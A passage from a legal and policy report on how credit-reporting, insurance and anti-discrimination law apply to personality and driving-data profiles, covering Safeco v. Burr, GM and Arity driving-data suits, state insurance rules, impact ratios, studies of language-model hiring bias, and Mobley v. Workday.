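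Safeco offered Charles Burr and Shannon Massey higher rates than its best ones without sending them notices. According to FindLaw, the trial court accepted Safeco's argument that a single, initial rate could not be an adverse action, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. In a companion case against GEICO, the Ninth Circuit held that an insurer owed a notice to anyone who would have paid less with a more favorable report.

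The Supreme Court rejected both extremes. A first premium can be an increase, partly because the Act refers to insurance "existing or applied for". But the report must be a "necessary condition" of the higher price, as Brooks (2007) explained in an article on the ruling. The comparison is with the price the applicant would have received if the insurer had not considered the credit score at all, according to the Ninth Circuit's later opinion in *Spano v. Safeco Insurance*. If $P(s)$ is the premium for someone with score $s$, and $P_0$ is the premium that the insurer would charge without looking at the score, the insurer owes a notice when:

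$$P(s) > P_0$$

Suppose an insurer would charge $1,200 a year to Dana or anyone like her without a profile.

| Conscientiousness score | Premium | Notice under the Ninth Circuit's rule | Notice under *Safeco* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Dana) | $1,320 | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | $1,200 | Yes | No |
| High | $1,050 | No | No |

GEICO's customer was in the same position as the person in the middle row, so GEICO had not broken the law. The Court worried that people would ignore the notices if insurers sent them to everyone without a perfect score. That concern is sensible, but the rule leaves some mistakes hidden. If the software wrongly gives a very careful person a middle score, she loses $150 a year and the insurer doesn't have to tell her that a profile exists.

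Once a customer has a policy, each new premium is compared with the previous one. Dana would get a notice with her first policy, but the insurer would not have to send another in years when the price stayed the same.

The Court also held that a company "willfully" breaks the Act if it recklessly disregards the law, which is how the word is usually read in civil cases. Safeco and GEICO had argued that only knowing violations counted. A company is reckless if its reading of the Act carries a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would. Safeco had misread the Act, but the text was unclear enough that its mistake was not reckless. Public Citizen's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* called the decision a mixed result for consumers, since it made penalties available in more cases but found neither insurer liable. The penalties matter in insurance because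 individual losses are small and few people would sue to recover $120.

An insurer might try to avoid the notice by presenting the same prices as discounts. It could call $1,320 its standard premium, then take off $120 for a middle score and $270 for a high one. If it would in fact charge $1,320 without a profile, Dana's premium has not increased. A court could disregard the label and ask what the insurer would have charged everyone if profiles did not exist, but Dana would find that amount hard to prove.

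### Admiral's Facebook discount

The best-known attempt to base insurance prices on inferred personality came in November 2016, when Admiral, a large British car insurer, prepared to launch firstcarquote, an app for young people insuring their first car. With the driver's permission, the app would look for signs of a careful personality in their Facebook posts and likes, and drivers who seemed careful would get a discount.

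The Guardian reported at the time that Admiral would look favorably on drivers whose posts used short, concrete sentences and lists, or who arranged to meet friends at a set time and place instead of just "tonight". Frequent exclamation marks could suggest overconfidence, as could writing "always" or "never" instead of "maybe". Admiral planned discounts of 5% to 15%, worth up to £350 a year, and promised not to raise anyone's premium because of their posts.

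Facebook stopped Admiral's plan hours before the launch. Its developer rules prohibited using Facebook data to decide whether someone was eligible for a product or what it would cost. Admiral released a reduced version in which customers used Facebook only to log in and verify their identity. Customers answered questions instead, so they at least knew what the insurer was assessing.

Admiral does not seem to have published evidence that people who use fewer exclamation marks have fewer crashes. Even if it had, teenagers could soon learn to write in lists to get a cheaper policy. Asking for permission was fairer than scoring people secretly, but it would not have left everyone free to refuse. If most careful drivers accepted the discount, those who refused would look riskier as a group, and the insurer would have reason to raise the full price, even for people who refused only to keep their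 posts private.

The plan failed because of one company's terms of service, which that company could change. In the United States, the FCRA might not have stopped it. An insurer that reads posts and calculates scores for its own use is not a consumer reporting agency, just as the freight company is not one when it builds its own model. A vendor that sold the scores to insurers probably would be.

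### General Motors and the driving reports

American insurers have gone much further with driving data. A driving score measures conduct rather than personality traits such as impulsiveness or disorganization, but it is the closest American test of how the FCRA applies when companies use records of everyday behavior to set prices.

This account comes mostly from drivers' allegations, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026). In 2016 General Motors launched Smart Driver, which presented feedback on people's driving as a game. It recorded hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour, late-night driving and trips without a seatbelt. GM sold the data, along with names, addresses and vehicle numbers, to the data companies Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Both companies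 calculated driving scores and sold insurers access to their databases.

Many of the drivers say they never knowingly joined. GM paid dealers to activate its connected-car service, OnStar, and penalized those that did not. Some dealers allegedly clicked through the consent screens themselves. One plaintiff, Chad Weaver, drove a 2023 Corvette insured by USAA. He says that in December 2023 USAA obtained his LexisNexis report and raised his premium by about $50 a month, although he had no accidents, tickets or claims.

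In January 2025, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with GM that bans the company for five years from giving drivers' location and behavior data to consumer reporting agencies. The final order also requires GM to give drivers more information and choice about their data. According to Crooks and Hintze, in *FTC Finalizes Order Against GM and OnStar Over Driver Data*, the FTC finalized it on January 14, 2026, and the complaint was for unfair and deceptive practices under the FTC Act. The FTC therefore did not have to establish that a driving report is a consumer report, although it plainly assumed in the order that some of GM's buyers are reporting agencies.

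In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to three dozen states over the sale of data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. That is about $21 per driver, though the money goes to the states. GM had reached a separate $12.75 million agreement with California earlier in the year, according to Walford (2026), *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*.

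### Accurate data without the context

The private lawsuits, which a federal judicial panel combined in Georgia, are more informative about the FCRA. On April 22, 2026, Judge Thomas Thrash let most of the 47 named drivers continue their claim that LexisNexis and Verisk had not taken reasonable steps to make their reports accurate. The companies disputed that the reports were inaccurate, that their procedures were poor, that anyone had suffered a loss and that any violation was willful. At this stage, they do not seem to have disputed that they were reporting agencies or that driving reports were consumer reports. The ruling is therefore weak authority on those definitions, though it suggests that two large data companies saw little to gain from contesting them.

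Some of the alleged errors were ordinary, such as a wrong birthdate or a trip recorded at the wrong time. Part of the LexisNexis data allegedly showed a negative number of driving events. Twenty-eight drivers also said the reports attributed driving to them that was done by other people using their cars. The companies replied that insurers set prices by vehicle or household, not by individual. Judge Thrash was not persuaded, because the reports carried the plaintiffs' names and could follow them after they changed cars or moved out.

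The argument most relevant to Dana was about context. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child has acted safely, but the report records it as a bad event. The companies relied on an earlier case in which a court held that an agency could report a late debt payment without explaining it. Thrash thought the comparison was poor because a bill is either overdue or not, while agencies choose their own definitions of bad driving, and "high speed" can include driving within the speed limit. He held that figures presented this way can be misleading, and that agencies must take some steps to make sure insurers understand them.

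This reasoning would help Dana show that her profile is misleading, because it omits her night shifts and because "low conscientiousness" has even less of a standard definition than "hard braking". A vendor would answer that the ruling concerns recorded events, which someone can check against the car's data, while courts have been reluctant to call an unverifiable claim inaccurate. The ruling only lets the case continue, and it does not bind other courts.

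Under *Safeco*, Thrash held that leaving out context could not be a willful violation, because no court or agency had clearly said that driving reports need it. Drivers who complain only of missing context must therefore prove actual losses, while those who allege that their reports contained plain errors or someone else's driving can still seek the larger damages for willful violations. He also dismissed the FCRA claims of nine drivers who had not alleged a premium increase or any other adverse action. The first vendors of personality profiles to be sued over missing context could likewise avoid the larger damages.

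### Allstate, Arity and the passenger on the bus

Arity, a data company owned by the insurer Allstate, allegedly paid other app makers to include software that tracked the phone's movement and sent the data to Arity. Phone data reveals less about driving than data from the car itself. The apps included Life360, which lets families see each other's locations, and Fuel Rewards, which helps people find cheap gas. Texas sued Allstate and Arity in January 2025, claiming that they had collected data on more than 45 million people, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). EFF, a digital rights group, said this was the state's first suit under its new privacy law. The suit also relies on the state's data broker and insurance laws.

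Much of Texas's case against Allstate has been about whether Texas courts have jurisdiction. In April 2025 a trial judge ruled that they had none over Allstate Corp. or its subsidiary Arity 875, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Appeal judges seemed divided over Arity 875 at oral argument on May 21, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reports. No decision appears to have followed, so no Texas court has yet ruled on whether the tracking was lawful.

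The private suit in Illinois has gone further. Thirty-nine car insurance customers say that the software could not reliably detect whether a phone's owner was driving, and that it recorded bus trips, taxi trips and a roller coaster ride as their driving. In March 2026 Judge Daniel held that a report of someone's "driving" is misleading if she was a passenger. He let the FCRA claim against Arity continue, including the allegation that Arity acted willfully, because the plaintiffs said it knew its data were unreliable.

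Daniel's ruling also shows why a data company might want the Act to cover it. Allstate and Arity argued that state laws could not require consent for something the FCRA allows without consent. Daniel agreed about Arity, because the plaintiffs had called it a reporting agency, and dismissed the state claims that it had supplied reports without permission. State claims based on a lack of notice survived. A reporting agency that sells profiles to insurers has a federal right to supply them without asking the people they describe, though it must meet duties of accuracy and disclosure. A company gains little from that status when it sells to employers, because it then needs certifications and the applicant's permission.

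Other drivers may never get a court ruling on their claims. Shrake (2025) reports in *EDTX Orders Driver Data Lawsuit Against Toyota, Progressive to Arbitration* that a federal judge in Texas paused a similar case because the driver had agreed to binding arbitration.

### Whether the factor is justified by risk

Courts also hesitate to second-guess insurance prices. Under the "filed rate" doctrine, a price approved by a state regulator is legally reasonable, and customers cannot sue the insurer for charging it. Daniel held that the doctrine blocked state claims for overpriced premiums, but he did not extend this to claims for fixed statutory damages. If an insurer used a useless personality score in an approved rate, customers would depend heavily on the regulator to notice.

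The states are the main regulators of insurance in the United States. Their laws generally say that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Unfair discrimination traditionally means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. An insurer may charge a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old for car insurance because 19-year-olds crash more. Pricing based on a conscientiousness score that doesn't predict claims would fail this test, even if the vendor had followed every procedure in the FCRA. California goes further for car insurance. It limits insurers to an approved list of factors and requires them to give the most weight to driving record, mileage and driving experience.

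Insurers argue that they need more data because those that cannot identify low-risk customers will lose them to competitors that can. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 careful drivers who each cost $600 a year in claims, and 1,000 careless ones who each cost $1,000. If it cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone $800 to cover its claims. If a competitor finds a way to identify the careful drivers and offers them $650, they will leave, and the first insurer will lose $200 on each remaining customer until it raises its price. Insurers also argue that accurate pricing is fair, since careful drivers would otherwise pay for other people's crashes, and that higher prices might persuade some people to drive better.

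Critics reply that a factor can predict claims partly because it stands in for race, which insurers may not use. The FTC examined this in a 2007 study of credit-based insurance scores, which use a person's credit history to predict claims. The scores predicted claims, but they also raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10% and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2%. When the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and income, the increases fell only slightly, to 8.9% and 3.5%. By that measure, about a ninth of the effect on Black drivers came from the scores standing in for those characteristics. Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the commissioners, dissented, objecting that the study relied on data insurers had chosen to supply.

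Insurers and critics can accept these figures and still disagree. Insurers can argue that the scores mostly measure risk, as intended. Critics can argue that Black drivers still pay more because of credit histories that reflect past discrimination, and that the legal test should be whether a less harmful factor would work nearly as well. The insurers' argument is strong for hard braking, which a driver can change and is obviously connected to crashes. It is much weaker for a personality score based on someone's writing, because the connection to crashes is less direct and the writing may also reveal the writer's background.

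### New York and Colorado

In Circular Letter No. 1 of January 2019, New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, told life insurers not to use outside data or algorithms unless they could show that the source did not rely on race or another protected characteristic and that the resulting decisions had a valid actuarial basis. Its examples of outside data included social media activity, shopping history and how someone looks in a photograph. The department also said that insurers could not cite a vendor's trade secrets as a reason for refusing to explain a decision.

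A second letter, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, extended the approach to underwriting and pricing in other kinds of insurance. Under its procedure, an insurer first checks whether its data or model has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets its needs. The department also expects insurers to show a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between each variable and the risk.

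An insurer would find it difficult to meet that last requirement with a score that the vendor has compared only with questionnaires. The documents are circular letters, so they explain how the regulator interprets existing law and do not create new offenses. But an insurer has good reason to follow them because it needs the regulator's goodwill for many years.

Colorado's SB 21-169, signed in July 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Such data include "social media habits", purchasing habits and location. Under the law, discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic that "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance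 practice, including expected losses.

Colorado lets insurers keep a factor that harms a protected group more than others if the price matches the risk, whereas New York also expects them to look for an alternative. If late-night driving adds 10% to expected claims and a protected group drives late at night more often than others, a 10% surcharge would fall more heavily on that group but would match the added cost. A 25% surcharge would exceed that cost, and the insurer would have trouble defending the difference.

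Colorado's first detailed rule took effect in November 2023 and applied to life insurers. It required them to have written policies for outside data and models, make senior managers and the board responsible for them, keep an inventory of what they use, and document how they test for unfair discrimination. In October 2025 the state extended the rule to health insurers and insurers of private cars.

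Testing is harder because insurers usually don't know their customers' race. A draft rule of September 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate it from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups. A difference of five percentage points in approvals, for instance, would have led to further tests of individual variables. Colorado had still not finalized the draft when it extended the governance rule two years later. The method is awkward because it would have insurers infer a sensitive trait about every applicant to find out whether other inferences were harming them. That seems acceptable if insurers use the estimates only for testing and only in aggregate, where errors about individuals matter less.

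### Rules for the vendors

Most states have less specific rules. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued versions of it by late 2025. The bulletin states that existing law applies to decisions insurers make with AI. Regulators that issue it expect each insurer to have a written program for governing AI, investigate its vendors, and seek contract terms that allow audits. The bulletin does not ban particular kinds of data or require a particular test for bias.

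This approach is weak because regulators supervise insurers, while vendors often own the models. A small insurer that licenses a score from a large data company may be unable to find out how it works, so regulators in all fifty states could question insurers about the same score without getting an answer. An NAIC working group has therefore been drafting a framework in 2025 and 2026 under which companies that supply data and models for pricing and underwriting would register with state regulators and answer to them more directly. Twelve states have also been testing standard questions for examining insurers' AI systems during 2026.

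Registration would help most if vendors had to submit evidence based on claims, which the FCRA does not require. A register that only recorded company names and contact details would add little.

### How much personality insurers use now

There is little public evidence that American insurers use inferred personality profiles to set prices or refuse coverage. Admiral's plan was British and never reached customers in its original form. The lawsuits against GM and Arity are about driving and phone use, and the published totals from the NAIC's surveys do not count personality scores separately.

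The lack of evidence that insurers use personality profiles is more reassuring for car insurance than for life insurance. Car insurers in many states must file their rates, so a regulator would have a fair chance of noticing a new personality factor, although companies can often keep the details of their models confidential. Life insurers generally have more freedom to choose whom they accept, and an applicant may learn only that she did not qualify for the best price.

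Insurers may already price some aspects of personality indirectly. Most states let car insurers use credit-based scores, although California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not. Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden argued in a 2007 article that credit history predicts crashes because the same traits, such as impulsiveness and a taste for risk, affect how people handle both money and cars. If they are right, a careless person with a poor credit score already pays more for insurance. An insurer considering personality profiles would then have to show that they add information to the credit and driving data it already has.

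## Discrimination by race, sex, age and disability

Dana's profile does not include her race, sex, age or health, and the software may never have received this information. These characteristics can still affect her score through her posting times, vocabulary and career gaps, which differ between groups.

US law recognizes two kinds of job discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact can occur without intent, when a tool that is neutral on its face excludes a protected group at a higher rate and the employer cannot justify using it. The Supreme Court adopted the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a power company whose diploma and intelligence test requirements excluded Black workers more often and had no significant relation to the jobs. In 1991 Congress wrote it into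 Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Personality software will mostly raise disparate impact claims, since few vendors set out to exclude anyone.

### How neutral data can disadvantage a group

One source of discrimination is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. If they count past hires as successes, the model reproduces the preferences of whoever did the hiring. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental résumé screener trained on ten years of mostly male applicants, because the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Bias can also compound through feedback loops, in which a biased tool's decisions become training data for its next version. Littler's *AI in the Garden State* describes New Jersey guidance on these loops.

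An input can also be a proxy for group membership. Black Americans work evening and night shifts more often than White Americans, so they may also post late at night more often. In the invented model that scored Dana, each standard deviation of late-night posting lowers the score by 0.2 points. Suppose Black applicants average 0.45 standard deviations more late-night posting than other applicants but are equally conscientious. Their predicted scores would still average 0.09 points lower, or 0.3 standard deviations of those scores. Removing race from the data would not close this gap, because the model never used race.

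Career gaps work similarly, because people take time out for illness, childbirth and caring for relatives. Older people are more likely to have a thin online presence. Crystal has predicted personality from attributes such as job title when it had too little text. Most nurses are women, so a nurse who rarely posts may get a personality score that partly reflects her sex.

Some traits also overlap with medical conditions. People with depression or an anxiety disorder, for example, tend to score high on neuroticism, so measuring that trait more accurately increases the risk of disability discrimination.

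### The impact ratio

The usual measure of disparate impact compares selection rates:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group selected}}{\text{share selected in the group with the highest rate}}$$

If an employer selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 48 of 100 White applicants, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 / 0.48, or about 0.63. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio that low doesn't prove a violation, because the employer can still justify the selection tool.

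Sample size matters. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Selecting 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from the other gives an even lower ratio, 0.60, but chance could easily explain that gap.

The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cutoff. The table uses the 0.3 standard deviation gap from the example above and assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

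| Share of White applicants who pass | Share of Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

The software and the applicants are the same in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.93 to an employer that will get 0.57 because it interviews only the top tenth.

Comparing selection rates by race and sex separately can also hide disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose an employer selects 14 of 50 Black women, 34 of 50 Black men, 34 of 50 White women and 14 of 50 White men. The ratio of selection rates is 1.00 by race and 1.00 by sex, but Black women and White men are selected at only 0.41 times the rate of Black men and White women.

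The ratio of selection rates between groups doesn't show why a gap exists or whether the score predicts anything. Random selection would do very well on this test despite predicting nothing. The ratio also leaves out people whom a sourcing tool never showed to a recruiter. Disparities by disability are especially hard to measure this way because many applicants don't disclose a disability, and conditions differ so much that a single rate means little.

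### Experiments with dialect and names

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to personality profiling. They gave five language models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and texts with the same meaning in Standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. The models linked African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", and matched its writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models' conviction rate was 68.7% for writers using African American English and 62.1% for those using Standard American English.

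When the researchers asked the models directly about Black people, the answers were mostly favorable, so a vendor that tests only for open prejudice could miss the bias. "Lazy" is also very close in meaning to "low conscientiousness". The study used models that are now old and involved no real applicants, but its method would work for testing any current product that reads posts.

Most audits of language models in hiring test for bias by changing the name on a résumé. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. At a typical cutoff, these differences would change similar candidates' chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

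In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models told not to discriminate still favored Black over White candidates and women over men when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Without those details, simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work. Suppressing the patterns inside the models that tracked race and sex cut the gaps to below 2.5 points. Title VII protects White men as well, so an employer could face claims from applicants of any race or sex.

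In these results, the group that a language model favors varies with the model and the prompt, so an audit of one combination is weak evidence about another.

Eightfold's Match Score is at issue in *Kistler*. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, which Eightfold published in 2025, compares its Match Score with general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 for the Match Score and 0.809 for the best general model. For combinations of race and sex, the figures were 0.906 and 0.773. Eightfold also reported that its score would rank a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general model.

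The vendor tested its own product on data it chose, against general models that had no training for the task. The results still make it plausible that a purpose-built model can be fairer than a recruiter's improvised chatbot prompt. But the study tested matching people to jobs, not inferring their character.

### Tools that narrow the gap

Some structured methods reduce disparities. In the review by Sackett and colleagues, Black applicants averaged about 0.79 standard deviations below White applicants on cognitive ability tests, but only 0.23 below in structured interviews. If half of White applicants pass, those gaps give impact ratios of about 0.43 for the tests and 0.82 for the interviews. Structured interviews also predicted performance better, so an employer that switches to them need not give up accuracy to reduce disparities.

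The same review found almost no racial difference in scores on conscientiousness questionnaires. If a vendor's inferred conscientiousness scores show a large gap between Black and White applicants, the gap is therefore more likely to come from the inference than from a difference in the trait.

Software can also help, depending on what it is designed to do. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman built résumé screeners from a large company's recruiting records. A conventional model, trained to pick people who resembled past successes, improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters had. A second model gave extra credit to candidates whose prospects were uncertain from the data, so that the company would learn about kinds of people it had seldom interviewed. It improved the quality and diversity of those selected. Dana's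 vendor does roughly the opposite when it treats an unusual record as a bad one.

### Personality tests as medical examinations

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts personality testing in two ways. It bars employers from using selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also bars them from requiring a medical examination or asking about disabilities before making a conditional job offer.

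*Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) shows how a personality test can fall under the restrictions on medical examinations. Rent-A-Center required employees seeking management jobs to take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose conditions such as depression and paranoia. The company refused to promote anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations", and three brothers named Karraker exceeded that limit. Rent-A-Center argued that it had scored the answers for vocational purposes and that no psychologist had diagnosed anyone.

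The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled for the brothers on this point. The test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and it hurt the prospects of people with such an illness, regardless of the company's purpose in using it. The court distinguished this test from tests of honesty, tastes and habits, which are not medical.

Most Big Five products probably fall on the permitted side, since psychologists developed the scales to describe ordinary variation in personality. An inferred neuroticism score is harder to classify, particularly if a vendor trains its model to match a clinical questionnaire. A vendor that reads public posts could also argue that it has neither examined nor questioned anyone. *Karraker* doesn't address that argument, although the court's attention to a test's effects would help an applicant.

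In 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consulting firm that says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. Aon's personality questionnaire, ADEPT-15, scores traits such as positivity, emotional awareness and liveliness, which the ACLU says are closely linked to the medical understanding of autism, depression and anxiety. According to Legal Dive, one item asks whether applicants have difficulty telling how someone feels from their face. An autistic applicant who answers honestly may lose points even when the job doesn't require reading facial expressions.

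Aon's video interview software, which builds on the same personality model and uses AI to score spoken answers, has also drawn objections. So has Aon's gridChallenge, a game-based cognitive test that allegedly produces racial disparities.

Aon advertised its assessments as "bias-free" and told candidates there was "no possibility of bias". The second statement may do more harm, because an applicant who believes it has no reason to ask for an accommodation. The complaint makes a good argument that the traits the test measures overlap with autistic traits, but this overlap does not show how many autistic people the test rejected, or for which jobs.

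In a more recent complaint, filed on October 6, 2026, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, whose Emotify test has applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that Emotify so closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism that using it before a job offer is probably an unlawful medical examination. That argument follows *Karraker* and does not depend on selection rates. Criteria could reply that reading emotions is part of some jobs, such as sales or nursing. That might justify testing the skill, but not necessarily before an offer.

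Speech software can also disadvantage people whose speech it transcribes poorly. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) describes a charge that HireVue's technology works worse for deaf and non-white applicants. HireVue said the interview in question did not use an AI assessment.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

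Discrimination law mainly binds employers, so Derek Mobley had to explain why it covered Workday, a software company. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, which federal discrimination law treats as an employer. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of screening out applicants, and it made no difference that software performed it.

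The agent theory fits software that rejects people or recommends rejecting them. It fits Dana's vendor less well, because the vendor supplies a description and a recruiter decides. But a vendor that stresses this limited role to avoid being treated as an agent looks more like a consumer reporting agency.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into, unlike most class actions. It covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's software allegedly kept from advancing since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin reasoned that although the applicants in the collective had applied for different jobs, they shared the central question of whether the recommendation system disadvantaged older people. The order was preliminary and did not find that the system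 discriminates. The appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that outside applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, so a similar case might fail there.

Lin's latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026, widened the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its California headquarters. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. Applicants in other states can therefore use California law against a California vendor, at least at this stage.

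The ruling also bears on Dana's nine-month employment gap. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that the software can screen people out based on signs of illness such as medical leave, and Lin let that ADA claim proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) lists employment gaps as one such sign. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. But work history is a job qualification, so the software could still detect a gap. Hughes still has to show that the software penalized gaps and that this hurt disabled applicants.

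Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

### The Justice Department and the states

Two weeks before that ruling, the Justice Department challenged the legal theory behind most of these claims. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9, advises the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. It concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after White candidates did better on it.

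The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under its proposed limits, employers would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and selection procedures would be presumed job-related. Plaintiffs would have to show that the particular practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account.

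Dana's vendor would benefit from all three. The Uniform Guidelines call for a validation study, and one common type has 34 "essential" documentation requirements by the opinion's count. A conscientiousness score that barely predicts performance would be hard to validate this way. It would easily pass the opinion's test, because wanting conscientious staff is rational. A structured interview would probably not qualify as an alternative because it costs more.

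The concern about quotas is reasonable, and 34 requirements are a lot for a small employer. But the presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 1991, as the opinion itself recounts, Congress overrode a Supreme Court decision that had left the burden of persuasion on workers. A focus on intent can also miss discrimination by software, because a vendor's model might exclude Black applicants by penalizing late posts without the vendor or the employer knowing.

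Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, responded on September 17, the date Mills gives. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* calls disparate impact a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and argues that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The states agree with the Justice Department that the doctrine can "smoke out" hidden intent, a phrase both documents use. But the states also apply it to unintentional harm, if a practice excludes people unnecessarily and a less harmful option exists.

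The states are right that the opinion's authority is limited. It binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the opinion cannot shield employers from private or state claims. It also covers only Title VII and expressly leaves age claims aside, and the ADA has its own wording on tests that screen people out. Much of *Mobley* would therefore survive even if courts adopted the opinion's reading of Title VII.

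Federal enforcement had shrunk before the opinion appeared. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC told its offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by September 30, 2025, and removed its guidance on AI and the ADA. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The FTC has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. That weakens part of the complaint against Aon, but not the charge that its "bias-free" advertising was deceptive.

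The opinion might even discourage vendors from fixing their models. It treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that stopped counting late posts to raise its impact ratio could be accused of this. The vendor would be safer if its reason for dropping the feature were that it does not predict job performance, and if it kept the test results that prove this.

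Applicants can still sue, but they rarely have the data to calculate an impact ratio. The FCRA may entitle Dana to a copy of her own profile, but the ratio requires the results of everyone who applied. An EEOC investigator could demand those records from the freight company. Without an investigator, Dana would have to file a lawsuit and persuade a judge to let it proceed before she could learn whether the software rejected people like her more often.

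## Political views and conformity

Dana has reposted messages supporting a strike at a former employer. A recruiter might infer her politics from these posts, and software can make similar guesses about people who have never posted about politics. These guesses are often wrong, but in much of the United States a private employer can legally reject an applicant because of them.

### Likes, networks and posts

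The 2013 study found that Facebook Likes can reveal which party someone supports. Someone's networks can reveal this too, because people tend to join groups that share their views. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relied on this tendency to establish the correct answers for its test, labeling 2,000 Reddit users Republican or Democratic according to which of two partisan forums had upvoted their comments. Five people then guessed each user's party from a sample of comments, and their majority guess matched the label 92% of the time.

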